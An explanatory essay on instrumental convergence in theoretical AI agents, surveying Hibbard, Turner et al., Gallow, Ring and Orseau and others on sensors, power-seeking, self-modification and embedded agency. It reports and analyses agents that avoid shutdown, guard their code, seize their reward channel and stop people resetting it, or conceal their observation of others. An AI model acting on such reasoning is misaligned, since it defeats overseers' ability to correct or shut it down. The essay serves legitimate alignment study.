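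According to Hibbard's book, an agent can learn more about its environment by adding cameras or raising their resolution, and it can do more by adding hands and voices or making its existing actuators stronger and more precise. It also needs computing power to interpret what it sees and energy to act. Hibbard expects scientific discovery and invention to increase these abilities far more than any single new part could.

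He expects agents to seek information because they learn their models from observations, so better observations lead to better predictions and higher utility. Better observations do have these effects, but his formula requires the agent to plan with a fixed model, so it doesn't count a better future model among the benefits of a new camera. The designer also has to include the camera's possible readings in the set of possible observations, and the agent needs a model of its own hardware to judge a change to it.

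Hibbard expects an agent to observe other agents' secrets if doing so raises expected utility, and to conceal its own, including the fact that it is observing them. Concealment would help the defender in the game with the private adviser, where she does worse only because the attacker knows that she can see. An agent that can process more information than others can also gain by making the environment more complicated, much as a firm with expertise in finance can benefit from contracts its customers don't understand.

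Hibbard calls these behaviours "unintended instrumental actions" rather than drives. His disagreement with Omohundro is partly about wording, since Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. The distinction still matters for predicting behaviour, because an agent with an independent urge to observe would keep adding cameras, whereas the agent in the example above stops at five.

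Hibbard thinks harmful instrumental actions are too numerous and subtle for designers to list and block one at a time. But a utility function can express any consistent set of preferences, so if people prefer a future in which machines don't spy on them or lie to them, some utility function expresses that preference. As a remedy, he proposes that the agent learn people's values statistically and use them to compute utility.

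For this to work, the agent must learn how much people mind, not just that they do. Suppose the 0.8 sensor in the guessing example works by spying on someone, and the learned utility function subtracts 0.15 for spying. The sensor is worth only 0.10, so the agent leaves the person alone. A perfect sensor is worth 0.30, so the agent would use it despite the penalty. If people would object to the second case just as strongly, the learned penalty is too small. Learning people's values accurately also requires observing them closely, and Hibbard describes his design as intrusive.

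### Power as a choice of futures

In 1980 Hibbard wrote a program that played the board game Othello and learned how much weight to give various features of a position. It improved greatly when he added a feature that counted the program's available moves and subtracted its opponent's. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

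Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a general theory of this advantage. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. To measure how much a state lets the agent achieve, they average over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

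Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$, since the agent is already there, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move straight to either of two states and stay there can pick the better one, so its POWER is 2/3. With three such states, its POWER is 3/4.

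Many goals favour keeping options open. For example, an agent might face a fork where the left path leads to one permanent end state and the right path leads to a choice of two. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these end states in six ways. In four of them the highest reward is on the right, so a patient agent goes right. Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this result for environments with suitable symmetries. Shutdown usually leaves an agent in a single end state, so their results imply that most reward functions give a patient agent reason to avoid shutdown.

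Seeking POWER isn't always the best choice, even by the paper's own definition of POWER. The paper describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability only 1/3, even though the first state offers more on average.

The agent in this theory always knows which state it is in, so it could learn nothing from a sensor. Turner and colleagues leave the study of agents that see only part of their environment to later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumptions that the agent sees everything and acts optimally. It finds that an agent tends to seek power if its choices are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect those choices.

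We can apply the same averaging to a sensor in a small case that Turner and colleagues don't consider. The world is in one of two equally likely hidden states, and the agent has two actions. Each combination of state and action has a random utility between 0 and 1. Without a sensor, the agent has to choose one action for both states, and its average score is 37/60, or about 0.617. With a perfect sensor, it can choose separately in each state, which raises its average score by 0.05 to 2/3.

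That average includes the half of all cases in which the same action is best in both states, so the sensor is worthless. In the other half, the sensor is worth 0.10 on average. If the agent had ten actions instead of two, the same action would be best in both states only one time in ten, so the sensor would be useful in 90% of cases. An agent with many actions is therefore much more likely to have a use for a sensor, even if we know nothing about its goals.

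Resources have a similar effect, because they add to what an agent can do. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made this argument formally in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They argue that an agent trades for resources only if seizing them would use up too many resources or be too risky, or if its utility function rules seizure out. Material for cameras and electricity to run them are both resources. But sight and action often make each other more useful, so an agent that put all its resources into cameras could end up unable to use what it saw.

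Empowerment is a measure that depends directly on an agent's sensors. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2014), define it as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can convey to its own sensors a given number of steps later. If nothing is random, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. An agent that can move to any of four rooms and tell them apart has 2 bits of empowerment. It has 1 bit if its camera can distinguish only the left side of the building from the right, or if its camera is perfect but it can reach only two rooms. If it is blind, it has none.

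However, empowerment doesn't match the value of information. In the guessing example, the 0.8 sensor is worth 0.10 but gives no empowerment, because the agent's guess doesn't affect the state the sensor shows. A delusion box makes the mismatch worse. In Hibbard's first world, the agent's actions don't affect the three bits, so it has no empowerment without the switch. With the switch on, it can make its two sensors show any of four combinations, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore value being able to delude itself.

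Turner and colleagues object to empowerment for other reasons. Empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and in some environments it keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. It can also be the same for two states even when one gives the agent more control over the sequence of states it passes through.

### Costs, random desires and the critics

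Gallow (2024) gives the most detailed criticism in *Instrumental divergence*. He separates the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, a machine sent to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible would only delay the milk by enhancing its own abilities first.

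The random-utility example shows how much the distinction matters. A perfect sensor helps half of all agents with two actions if it is free. If an agent has to give up $c$ to get it, where $c$ is less than 0.5, the proportion for which it is worth the price is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2c)^4.$$

This is about 33% at a price of 0.05 and about 20% at 0.10. The sensor never makes any of these agents worse off when it is free, but most of them should not buy it at a modest price.

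Gallow then asks what we should expect from a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we know nothing about her desires. He gives each possible world an independent random value, with the same average for every world. In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds that if the values follow a normal distribution and she has several options, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. She also tends to choose options that allow more choices later and, in many simple decisions, to preserve her own desires.

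He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose afterwards. A bias towards more choices doesn't amount to a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. Each time she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices.

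Gallow doesn't discuss sensors separately, but his method gives a result for them. Suppose again that there are two equally likely hidden states and two actions, and that Sia can look before acting without using any resources. Her desires may depend on whether she looked as well as on what happened, so she may dislike looking itself. If all the values are independent and follow the same normal distribution, she prefers to look about 58% of the time. With ten actions, this rises to about 78%. Looking lets her choose separately in each state, so this is an example of her bias towards options that allow more choices. The bias is weak when she can do little with what she sees.

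Much depends on whether Sia may care about looking for its own sake. Gallow criticises formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, for starting from "small world" decisions, in which an agent's desires can't distinguish between two ways of reaching the same outcome. He thinks real agents may have such desires, so arguments about unknown agents shouldn't exclude them. This criticism is weaker for a model-based agent whose designer has made its utility independent of the condition of its sensors. Such an agent has no aversion to looking, but the objection about costs still fully applies to it.

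Some agents would pay to avoid an observation. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia wants only paperclips, and a perfectly reliable predictor has given her 100 of them if she will later hand one over. Before that decision, she can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Sia follows evidential decision theory and expects her later self to choose based on what it knows then. If she learns the prediction, her later self will refuse to hand over the paperclip, so she expects to end up with none. If she pays to avoid learning it, her later self will hand one over, so she expects to end up with 9. Not knowing is valuable to her because she cannot bind her later self. If she could commit to handing over the paperclip whatever she learned, she would not need to pay and would expect to end up with 99.

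Critics have also attacked the general thesis. *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* (2024) argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support its alarming conclusions. This is less of a problem for the sensor argument, where promoting a goal can mean raising expected utility. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, presents five challenges to the leading theorems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, just as a state that seeks power may still care somewhat about people in other countries. Similarly, what an agent would do to keep observing depends on how strong its motive to observe is.

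Turner and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that treating every reward function as equally likely may be misleading, because designers usually try to specify good ones, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the thesis. It defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for agents making choices in a finite decision tree, and concludes that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour if agents can gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power would have the resources for any number of sensors, but it could also fix many things in place and then not need to watch them.

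### What different agents protect

An agent's utility function also affects which sensors and which parts of itself it has reason to protect. Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can read and overwrite the agent's code. They define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward learner with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent.

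Ring and Orseau show this for a special case in which the agent's code can take only two forms, the original program and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to show a reward of 0. While the original program is running, the best it can do is set the box to show a reward of 1. If something replaces it with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is best for both. The argument covers agents with full knowledge of their environment, but Ring and Orseau expect agents that learn to behave similarly.

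The result depends on the false reward stopping when the code changes. If the box kept showing a reward of 1 after the replacement, the reward learner would lose nothing and have no reason to guard its code.

When the result does hold, the deluded agent still needs to see threats. Suppose it expects to collect a reward of 1 for each of the next hundred steps, and there is a 10% chance that someone is about to delete its code. A camera that would reveal 80% of such attempts in time for the agent to stop them is worth $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 8$ units of reward. If the agent cannot stop them, the camera is worth nothing. Pictures of Hibbard's dogs would be useful to this agent only if the dogs threatened its operation.

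The goal of surviving can also discourage observation. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out if the danger later disappears.

Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because to survive they may need information that the delusion box would block. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it may pursue its goal without the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to keep its code intact, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

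Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a related conclusion about reward-seekers in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). An agent that learns from reward can explain its past rewards either by how well things were going in the world or by the number that reached its reward sensor. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as the sensor works properly. A sufficiently capable agent therefore has reason to test which is right by interfering with the sensor. If the reward follows the number, the agent has reason to take control of that number and prevent people from changing it back. The argument makes several assumptions about how the agent learns and plans, and about how much it loses by running the test.

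A model-based agent with a suitable utility function gains nothing from a false number, but like a reward-seeker, it may guard its code and gather resources, because it can't look after the dogs if someone has deleted it. It has reason to defend the accuracy of the sensors that could change what it does for the dogs, while the reward-seeker defends its reward channel and whatever warns it of interference. Both might therefore fight to keep a camera running. If each had only one camera, the model-based agent would need to point it at the dogs, and the reward-seeker would need to point it at anyone approaching its hardware.

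## What an agent must know about its own body to protect it

An agent has reason to guard a sensor only if, according to its model, the sensor can fail and the agent's actions affect whether it does. Suppose a sensor will be worth $V$ over the rest of its life. If the agent expects to lose it with probability $p$ when it does nothing and $p'$ when it takes precautions, the precautions are worth

$$(p - p')\,V.$$

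The 0.8 sensor from the guessing example adds 0.10 to each decision, so it is worth 100 over the next 1,000 decisions without discounting. An agent that can cut the risk of losing it from 5% to 1% should give up as much as 4 to do so. An agent that believes the sensor can't break sets both probabilities to 0 and gives up nothing. An agent that thinks the sensor breaks purely by chance won't take precautions either, though it may want a spare.

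The agents in Hibbard's examples try the switch during training and learn that they can lose their sight, and they can undo the loss each time. An agent can't learn about hammers this way, because if it smashes its only camera, it learns what hammers do to cameras too late to save that one, and if it smashes its processor, it can no longer learn at all.

Until Hibbard's agent has hit its camera once, its way of choosing a model discourages caution. Suppose two programs are identical except that one includes a ten-bit rule that hitting the camera turns the picture black permanently. Before the first hit, both programs fit the agent's history equally well, so it chooses the shorter one however long the history gets. AIXI keeps every program, so it would still give the longer one odds of 1 to 1,024, which justifies giving up about 0.1 units of utility to protect a sensor worth 100. But it gives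 similar weight to programs of the same length in which hitting the camera improves the picture, so even this small reason for caution may cancel out.

The training period makes matters worse, because a knowledge-seeking agent has a motive to try whatever it hasn't tried yet, including the hammer.

### Agents outside and inside their worlds

The theory behind these agents leaves out their bodies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. AIXI acts on its environment from outside and assumes that nothing there can overwrite its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

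*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such dualist agents with embedded agents, which are part of their environment, as every real machine is. Because an embedded agent is made of parts, it can improve itself by changing them, but other things can damage it. Its environment may also be large enough to contain copies of it.

AIXI can't include itself in its model of the world, because it considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same problem arises when the environment contains a second AIXI. Results about how well AIXI learns assume that the true environment is one that AIXI considers, so they don't apply in these cases. A computable agent faces a milder version of the problem. A complete simulation of its world would have to include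 the agent running that simulation, so the agent has to use a rough model of itself.

An agent's body can affect its payoff even when nothing threatens the body. In one example from the debate about AIXI, a robot plays a game in which it can cooperate with its partner or exploit it, but it can find out how to exploit it only by a long computation. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If the robot exploits a cooperating partner, it gets 3 and the partner gets 0. If the partner defects, each gets 1. The partner can't read the robot's program, but it can feel heat, and it defects whenever the robot warms up. A computable version of AIXI that runs through a huge number of programs at every step is always hot, so it gets 1. It could get 2 by computing less, but none of its actions let it do that.

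### The anvil problem

In the anvil problem, a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI stands under an anvil hanging from a rope. A person standing there would know that cutting the rope would end all their plans. But AIXI's value equations assume the best action at every future step, so the robot calculates as though it will still be choosing actions after the anvil lands on it.

How much an agent must know about its own body to protect it is easy to overstate. A dualist agent can represent its own destruction, say by a falling anvil, with a program in which what it sees stays black after the anvil falls and its actions no longer affect the world, so choosing the best action makes no difference. If the agent's utility depends on the state of the world, it still assigns the right value to a world without it.

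Hibbard writes in his book that the standard equations cannot express damage to the agent. This seems too strong for the loss of sight or movement, since the equations handle his own example of a switch that takes away the agent's sight. But he is right about damage to the agent's planning. If a knock on the head left the robot able to look only three steps ahead instead of ten, the equations would still assume that its later choices were perfect. A program could capture the change only by ignoring the agent's actions and simulating the weaker planner instead.

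In the anvil case, the robot's main problem is a lack of evidence. Nothing in its history favours a program in which the anvil ends the robot's influence over one in which everything carries on as before, and the second program may well be shorter.

### Evidence from scratches and from other machines

One reply is that an agent can learn about destruction from milder events. If a hand covers the lens, the picture goes dark until the hand moves away. A scratch leaves a permanent blur, and a weak battery slows the motors. From such events the agent can learn, for example, that its picture depends on its lens, a particular object in the world.

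The agent can also watch what happens to other machines. Once it has seen hammers break several cameras, it needs a general rule that hard blows break glass. An exception for its own lens would now take extra bits, so the preference for short programs that earlier made the agent careless now leads it to protect the lens.

The agent needs evidence both of what could damage its parts and of which parts it observes through. If it knew that a blow would break a certain lens but not that its own picture came through that lens, it would have no reason to protect the lens. A mirror or a second camera pointed at the robot would help it gather this evidence.

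It is harder for a robot to learn that it must protect its processor. Suppose someone switches the robot off for an hour and then on again. In the robot's history, the last observation before the pause comes directly before the first one after it, and the only trace of the pause is a jump in the clock. Every pause on record ended with another observation, so from its own pauses alone the robot would learn that observations always resume. It can get the missing evidence by seeing that some other robots never start again, but to apply that evidence to itself, it must conclude that it is the same kind of machine.

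A designer could also reduce what the agent has to learn by building the relevant facts into the model from the start, or by subtracting utility for every hard blow. People get similar help from pain, which warns them of damage, and from parents, who keep them away from dangers they don't yet understand. Subtracting utility for blows gives up part of Hibbard's idea, because the agent would then value the condition of its body for its own sake and not only for what the body lets it do.

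### Putting the agent into the theory

Some researchers have tried to repair the theory itself. The most direct repair Wyeth and Hutter discuss, joint AIXI, predicts the agent's actions along with its observations, as the output of a single program. The programs it considers can therefore include ones in which events in the world change the agent's actions.

Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that only repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, none of which a computer could generate, joint AIXI never becomes permanently sure of this pattern. Nobody knows whether it would ever choose one of these sequences itself. If joint AIXI rescales its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1, however, it can learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing observations.

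Reflective AIXI adds an oracle to the candidate environments that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. This puts the agent on the same level of computability as its candidate environments, so those environments can include worlds that contain such agents. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power. They say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself, and the same is true of damage that slows its thinking.

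Orseau and Ring went furthest in treating the agent as part of its environment. In their framework, space-time embedded intelligence, the environment computes the agent and at each step produces the agent that will exist at the next. Destruction needs no special treatment, because it just means that the next agent does nothing. But the value of an agent depends on the probability that the environment turns it into each possible successor, and Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to calculate that probability. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

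### What death is worth to the agent

AIXI already has a value for its own death, though its definition never mentions death. Some programs stop producing observations at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

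$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha).$$

They prove that the agent values such an end exactly as it would value an inescapable state that always gives a reward of 0. The agent avoids certain death whenever it has an alternative if all its other rewards are positive, and seeks death if they are all negative.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which plan is best here, because the agent collects the constant only while it is alive. Usually the constant makes no difference, since it raises the total for every plan by the same amount. We can see the effect in a small environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 2, but half the time the risky action kills the agent before it gets the reward. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second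 for 1/4, and so on.

Always playing safe is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \ldots = 1$. An agent that always takes the risk survives to collect its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so always taking the risk is worth $2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \ldots\right) = \tfrac23$. If we add $c$ to every reward, the two values become $1 + c$ and $(2+c)/3$, which are equal at $c = -\tfrac12$.

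| Added to every reward | Always safe | Always risky | Always risky, if the reward for being dead shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| −3 | −2.00 | −0.33 | −2.33 |

When the constant is below −0.5, the agent prefers the risky action, even though both rewards are still positive just below that point. In the last column, the designer represents death as an explicit state and shifts its reward along with the others, so the safe action stays ahead by a third whatever the constant.

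An agent that loses its camera still receives rewards, unlike one that loses its processor. If the agent will live equally long with or without the camera, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how much the camera is worth to it. A designer could therefore use such a constant to make an agent reckless with its processor without changing how careful it is with its camera.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. It would also still have a use for its sensors, at least until it found a way to die.

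Zero is an odd value for a model-based agent's death. Hibbard's utilities run from 0 to 1, so an agent that counts nothing after its history ends rates its death as equal to the worst possible world. But Hibbard's dogs would go on living without the machine that looks after them. Suppose the machine can save them from a fire only by destroying itself. If it does, the dogs will have a utility of 0.8 at each later step, compared with 0.1 if the machine survives and lets them burn their paws. An agent that counts nothing after its own end compares 0 with 0.1 and stays out of the fire, while one that still counts the dogs compares 0.8 with 0.1 and goes in.

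The general version of AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance* allows the second kind of agent, because it assigns utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. A designer could give a finite history the utility the world is likely to have after it ends. How strongly a model-based agent protects itself therefore depends partly on how its designer chooses to score histories in which the observations stop.

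Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability is related to death. A program that stops predicting may just have no more predictions to make, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and values its plan by the worst of these distributions.

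In the small environment, the lowest possible reward at any step is 1. The agent therefore values the risky action as if it received 1 at every step after its death, which gives $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 = \tfrac43$, so it takes the risk. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the value would fall back to $\tfrac23$ and the agent would choose the safe action. Under this reading, the agent's choice depends on the range of possible rewards but is no longer affected by adding a constant to all of them.

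### What survivors learn

Even an agent that wants to live may wrongly conclude from experience that a dangerous action is safe. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the action kills half the time, and otherwise believes that the action is harmless. Each time it takes the action and survives, the odds that the action is dangerous halve. After ten survivals, they have fallen from 99:1 to about 0.1:1, so the agent is 91% sure that the action is harmless.

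The agent's arithmetic is correct, since survival is more likely if the action is harmless. But if the action is as deadly as the agent first thought, only about one in 1,000 such agents gets this far, and the others have died and can't hold a more accurate belief. An agent can't observe its own death, the one event that would count against safety. Martin and colleagues prove that the probability AIXI assigns to dying on its actual course tends to zero as it goes on living, whatever the true risk.

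The result doesn't cover dangers that the agent avoids. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is harmless and can keep believing that it would die.

A broken camera doesn't create this bias as long as the agent survives to record the break. For fatal risks, the agent can correct the bias by watching other machines, because it can record their deaths. If it has seen one machine of its own kind die from the risky action, it can reject the program in which the action is harmless to such machines, however often it has survived the action itself.

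### Memory as a sensor for the past

An agent's memory works much like a sensor that shows the past. The theory's value equations assume that every future choice is based on the full and correct history, so a dualist agent expects to remember everything it has ever done or seen. It would therefore have no reason to protect its hard disk, just as it would have no reason to step out from under the anvil.

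A false memory can be worse than none. Suppose an agent saw the dogs in one of four rooms and has to return to that room, but there is a 90% chance that something has changed its record to a different room. If the agent trusts its memory, it goes to the right room 10% of the time, compared with 25% if it guesses at random. If it can tell whether the record has changed, it can trust an unchanged record and otherwise guess among the three rooms not on record, which gives $0.1 + 0.9/3$, or 40%.

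Changes to memory also threaten the part of Hibbard's scheme that protects against delusion. An intruder who can edit the history can delete the action that started a recording, and the recording then looks to the agent like real dogs. The agent has no reason to make such an edit itself, but it may not notice when someone else makes one.

Orseau and Ring studied "memory-modifying environments". In Hibbard's account, their agent looks for changes to its memory mainly by checking whether its history is consistent with its program. If the history includes an action the program would never have chosen, the history must be false. But an intruder who knows the program can write a false history containing only actions the program would have chosen. Orseau and Ring conclude that an agent can't always be certain whether its memory has changed.

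They also construct an environment of this kind in which any deterministic reward learner always gets 0, while an agent that chooses at random among $|A|$ actions averages $1/|A|$, or 0.25 with four actions. The environment can compute a deterministic agent's action in advance and withhold the reward for that action, but it can't do this to an agent that chooses at random.

Hibbard thinks a more realistic agent would have a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor change, and a larger vulnerable one. The agent could keep secret keys in the secure memory and use them to protect the rest with message authentication codes. Such a code is a short tag calculated from a record and a key. Someone who alters the record without knowing the key has to guess the new tag, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag correctly is $2^{-128}$. Guarding the secure memory then becomes an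 instrumental action, because all the other records depend on it.

The tags show that a record has changed but don't restore the original, so the agent would also need copies. An intruder could still replace a record with an older version that has a valid tag, unless the secure memory also tracks which version is the latest. Hibbard simply assumes that the environment can't reach the secure part, so that part is a dualist agent, separate from the environment, inside an agent that is otherwise embedded in it.

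A tag also cannot show that a record was true in the first place. *MutMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for long-lived AI agents, separates the integrity of a record from its truth and notes that a false claim can carry a correct signature. If the delusion box is on when the agent stores an observation, the agent will tag the false observation as it would any other, and the tag will still be valid years later.

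## Agents that model themselves and judge changes to their hardware

An agent whose model includes its own camera and processor can use that model to judge replacements for them as well as threats to them. Hibbard raised this possibility in 2012. An agent might change its hardware to gain computing power or to observe and act more effectively. He noted that model-based utility functions motivate the agents in his examples to preserve their ability to observe, and "may also motivate agents to increase their ability to observe the environment".

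Hibbard suggests this but does not prove it, and neither of his example worlds contains an action that improves a sensor. His proof concerns changes to the agent's policy.

### Why an ideal agent leaves its policy alone

Hibbard lets a policy $\pi$ replace itself. After a history $h$, it outputs a pair $\langle a', \pi' \rangle$, which consists of the next action and the policy that will choose the action after that. Its value is

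$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao).$$

These equations resemble the earlier value equations, but they account for which policy will be in charge later. The agent's own policy, $\pi^*$, always outputs the pair with the highest value. It keeps itself if doing so is among the best options.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that $\pi^*$ never replaces itself. The proof is by contradiction:

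1. Suppose that after some history $h$, taking action $a'$ and switching to another policy $\pi'$ is worth more than taking any action and keeping $\pi^*$. Then it is worth more than taking $a'$ and keeping $\pi^*$.
2. Both of these values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities. For at least one observation $o$, $\pi'$ must therefore be worth more than $\pi^*$ after the history $h' = ha'o$.
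3. The utility of $h'$ and the discount factor are the same for both policies, so the pair that $\pi'$ outputs after $h'$ must be worth more than the pair that $\pi^*$ outputs.
4. But $\pi^*$ by definition outputs the most valuable pair, so this is impossible.

The proof assumes that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. Hibbard's book, where the result is Proposition 8.1, adds the assumption that the agent has enough computing power to evaluate the equations exactly. The result applies to observation-based utility functions as well as model-based ones.

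An agent can keep the same policy and still get better sensors. A policy is a rule for turning histories into actions, and one of those actions can be to order a camera. The agent can follow the same rule before and after the camera arrives, as long as the set of possible observations includes the camera's readings and the agent's model can predict them.

The proposition also doesn't stop the agent from improving its predictions. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its existing model to look ahead and judge a more accurate one. It has to learn the better model from its history, which is why relearning is part of the agent's definition.

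Extra computing power would be worthless to the agent in the proposition, because the proof assumes it already has all it needs. A real agent can only approximate the equations and could benefit from more, but the proof doesn't cover such an agent.

### Which utility function judges the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that much depends on the equations Hibbard chose. It describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. Submitting a certain command instead of a move replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives 1 to everything.

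Suppose the agent now expects a utility of 0.5 per move and would score 0 by its original utility function once it no longer cared about winning. With a discount factor of 0.9, and counting from the next move, three types of agent would value the two options as follows:

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy expected to choose later moves | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug |
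|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | the present one | the one it will have then | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to using the bug and may ruin its play by accident. Dualist agents are typically ignorant in this sense. The realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying to win if it changed its utility function, so it leaves the function alone. Hibbard's equations describe a realistic agent.

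Everitt, Filan and colleagues also strengthened Hibbard's result. Hibbard proved that at least one best policy never modifies itself, while they proved that every best policy makes only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Their guarantee covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to.

Their theorem doesn't require a utility function that punishes self-modification. They see this as an advantage because some modifications are useful, such as making the code run faster while behaving almost identically.

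But the theorem assumes that what the agent expects to observe doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Replacing a camera breaks this assumption, since a better camera is supposed to change what the agent observes. To apply the theorem to a camera replacement, a designer would have to treat the camera as part of the outside world, which the agent changes through ordinary actions.

A realistic agent may also have reason to observe less. Designers sometimes make an agent explore at random so that it doesn't get stuck with a mistaken model. The agent usually calculates that a random action lowers expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

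### Learning what an upgrade is worth

An agent with limited computing power can't calculate exactly what it would do with a faster processor, because it would have to run the faster processor's calculations on its slower one and couldn't finish them in time. The usual value equations also can't represent an action that expands the agent's sets of actions and observations or improves its predictions.

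In 2014, Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposed that the agent learn from experience how well it does after different kinds of action. It would do this in four steps:

1. At time $t$, the agent goes back to each past step $i$ and calculates how well things have gone since then:

$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

2. It rounds these values to a finite set of numbers and adds them to its history, alongside its observations.
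3. It finds the most probable program for this expanded history, again preferring shorter programs. The program now has to explain the agent's values as well as its observations, so it includes a model of how the agent performs.
4. For each possible next action, the program gives a probability to each value that might follow. The agent averages these values and takes the action with the highest average.

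The division in the first step scales a short run up to an endless one. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent has had a utility of 0.8 at each of three steps, the discounted sum is 2.168 and the divisor is 0.271. The result is 8, the discounted sum of a utility of 0.8 at every step of an endless run.

The agent doesn't look beyond its next action, so it doesn't have to assume what form it will take later. If adding memory has tended to raise its later values, a program that captures this pattern will predict higher values for adding memory again. Hibbard compares this to research by Ferreira, who found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and how strongly it plays. That relationship can predict the strength of an improved program before anyone builds it.

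An agent with a limited history and limited computing power learns only an approximate model of itself, so the self-model doesn't have to contain a perfect copy of the agent. But a model-based utility function introduces a circularity, because the recorded values depend on utility, utility depends on the learned model, and the agent learns the model from a history that includes the recorded values. Hibbard breaks the circle by computing utility with a model from an earlier time step.

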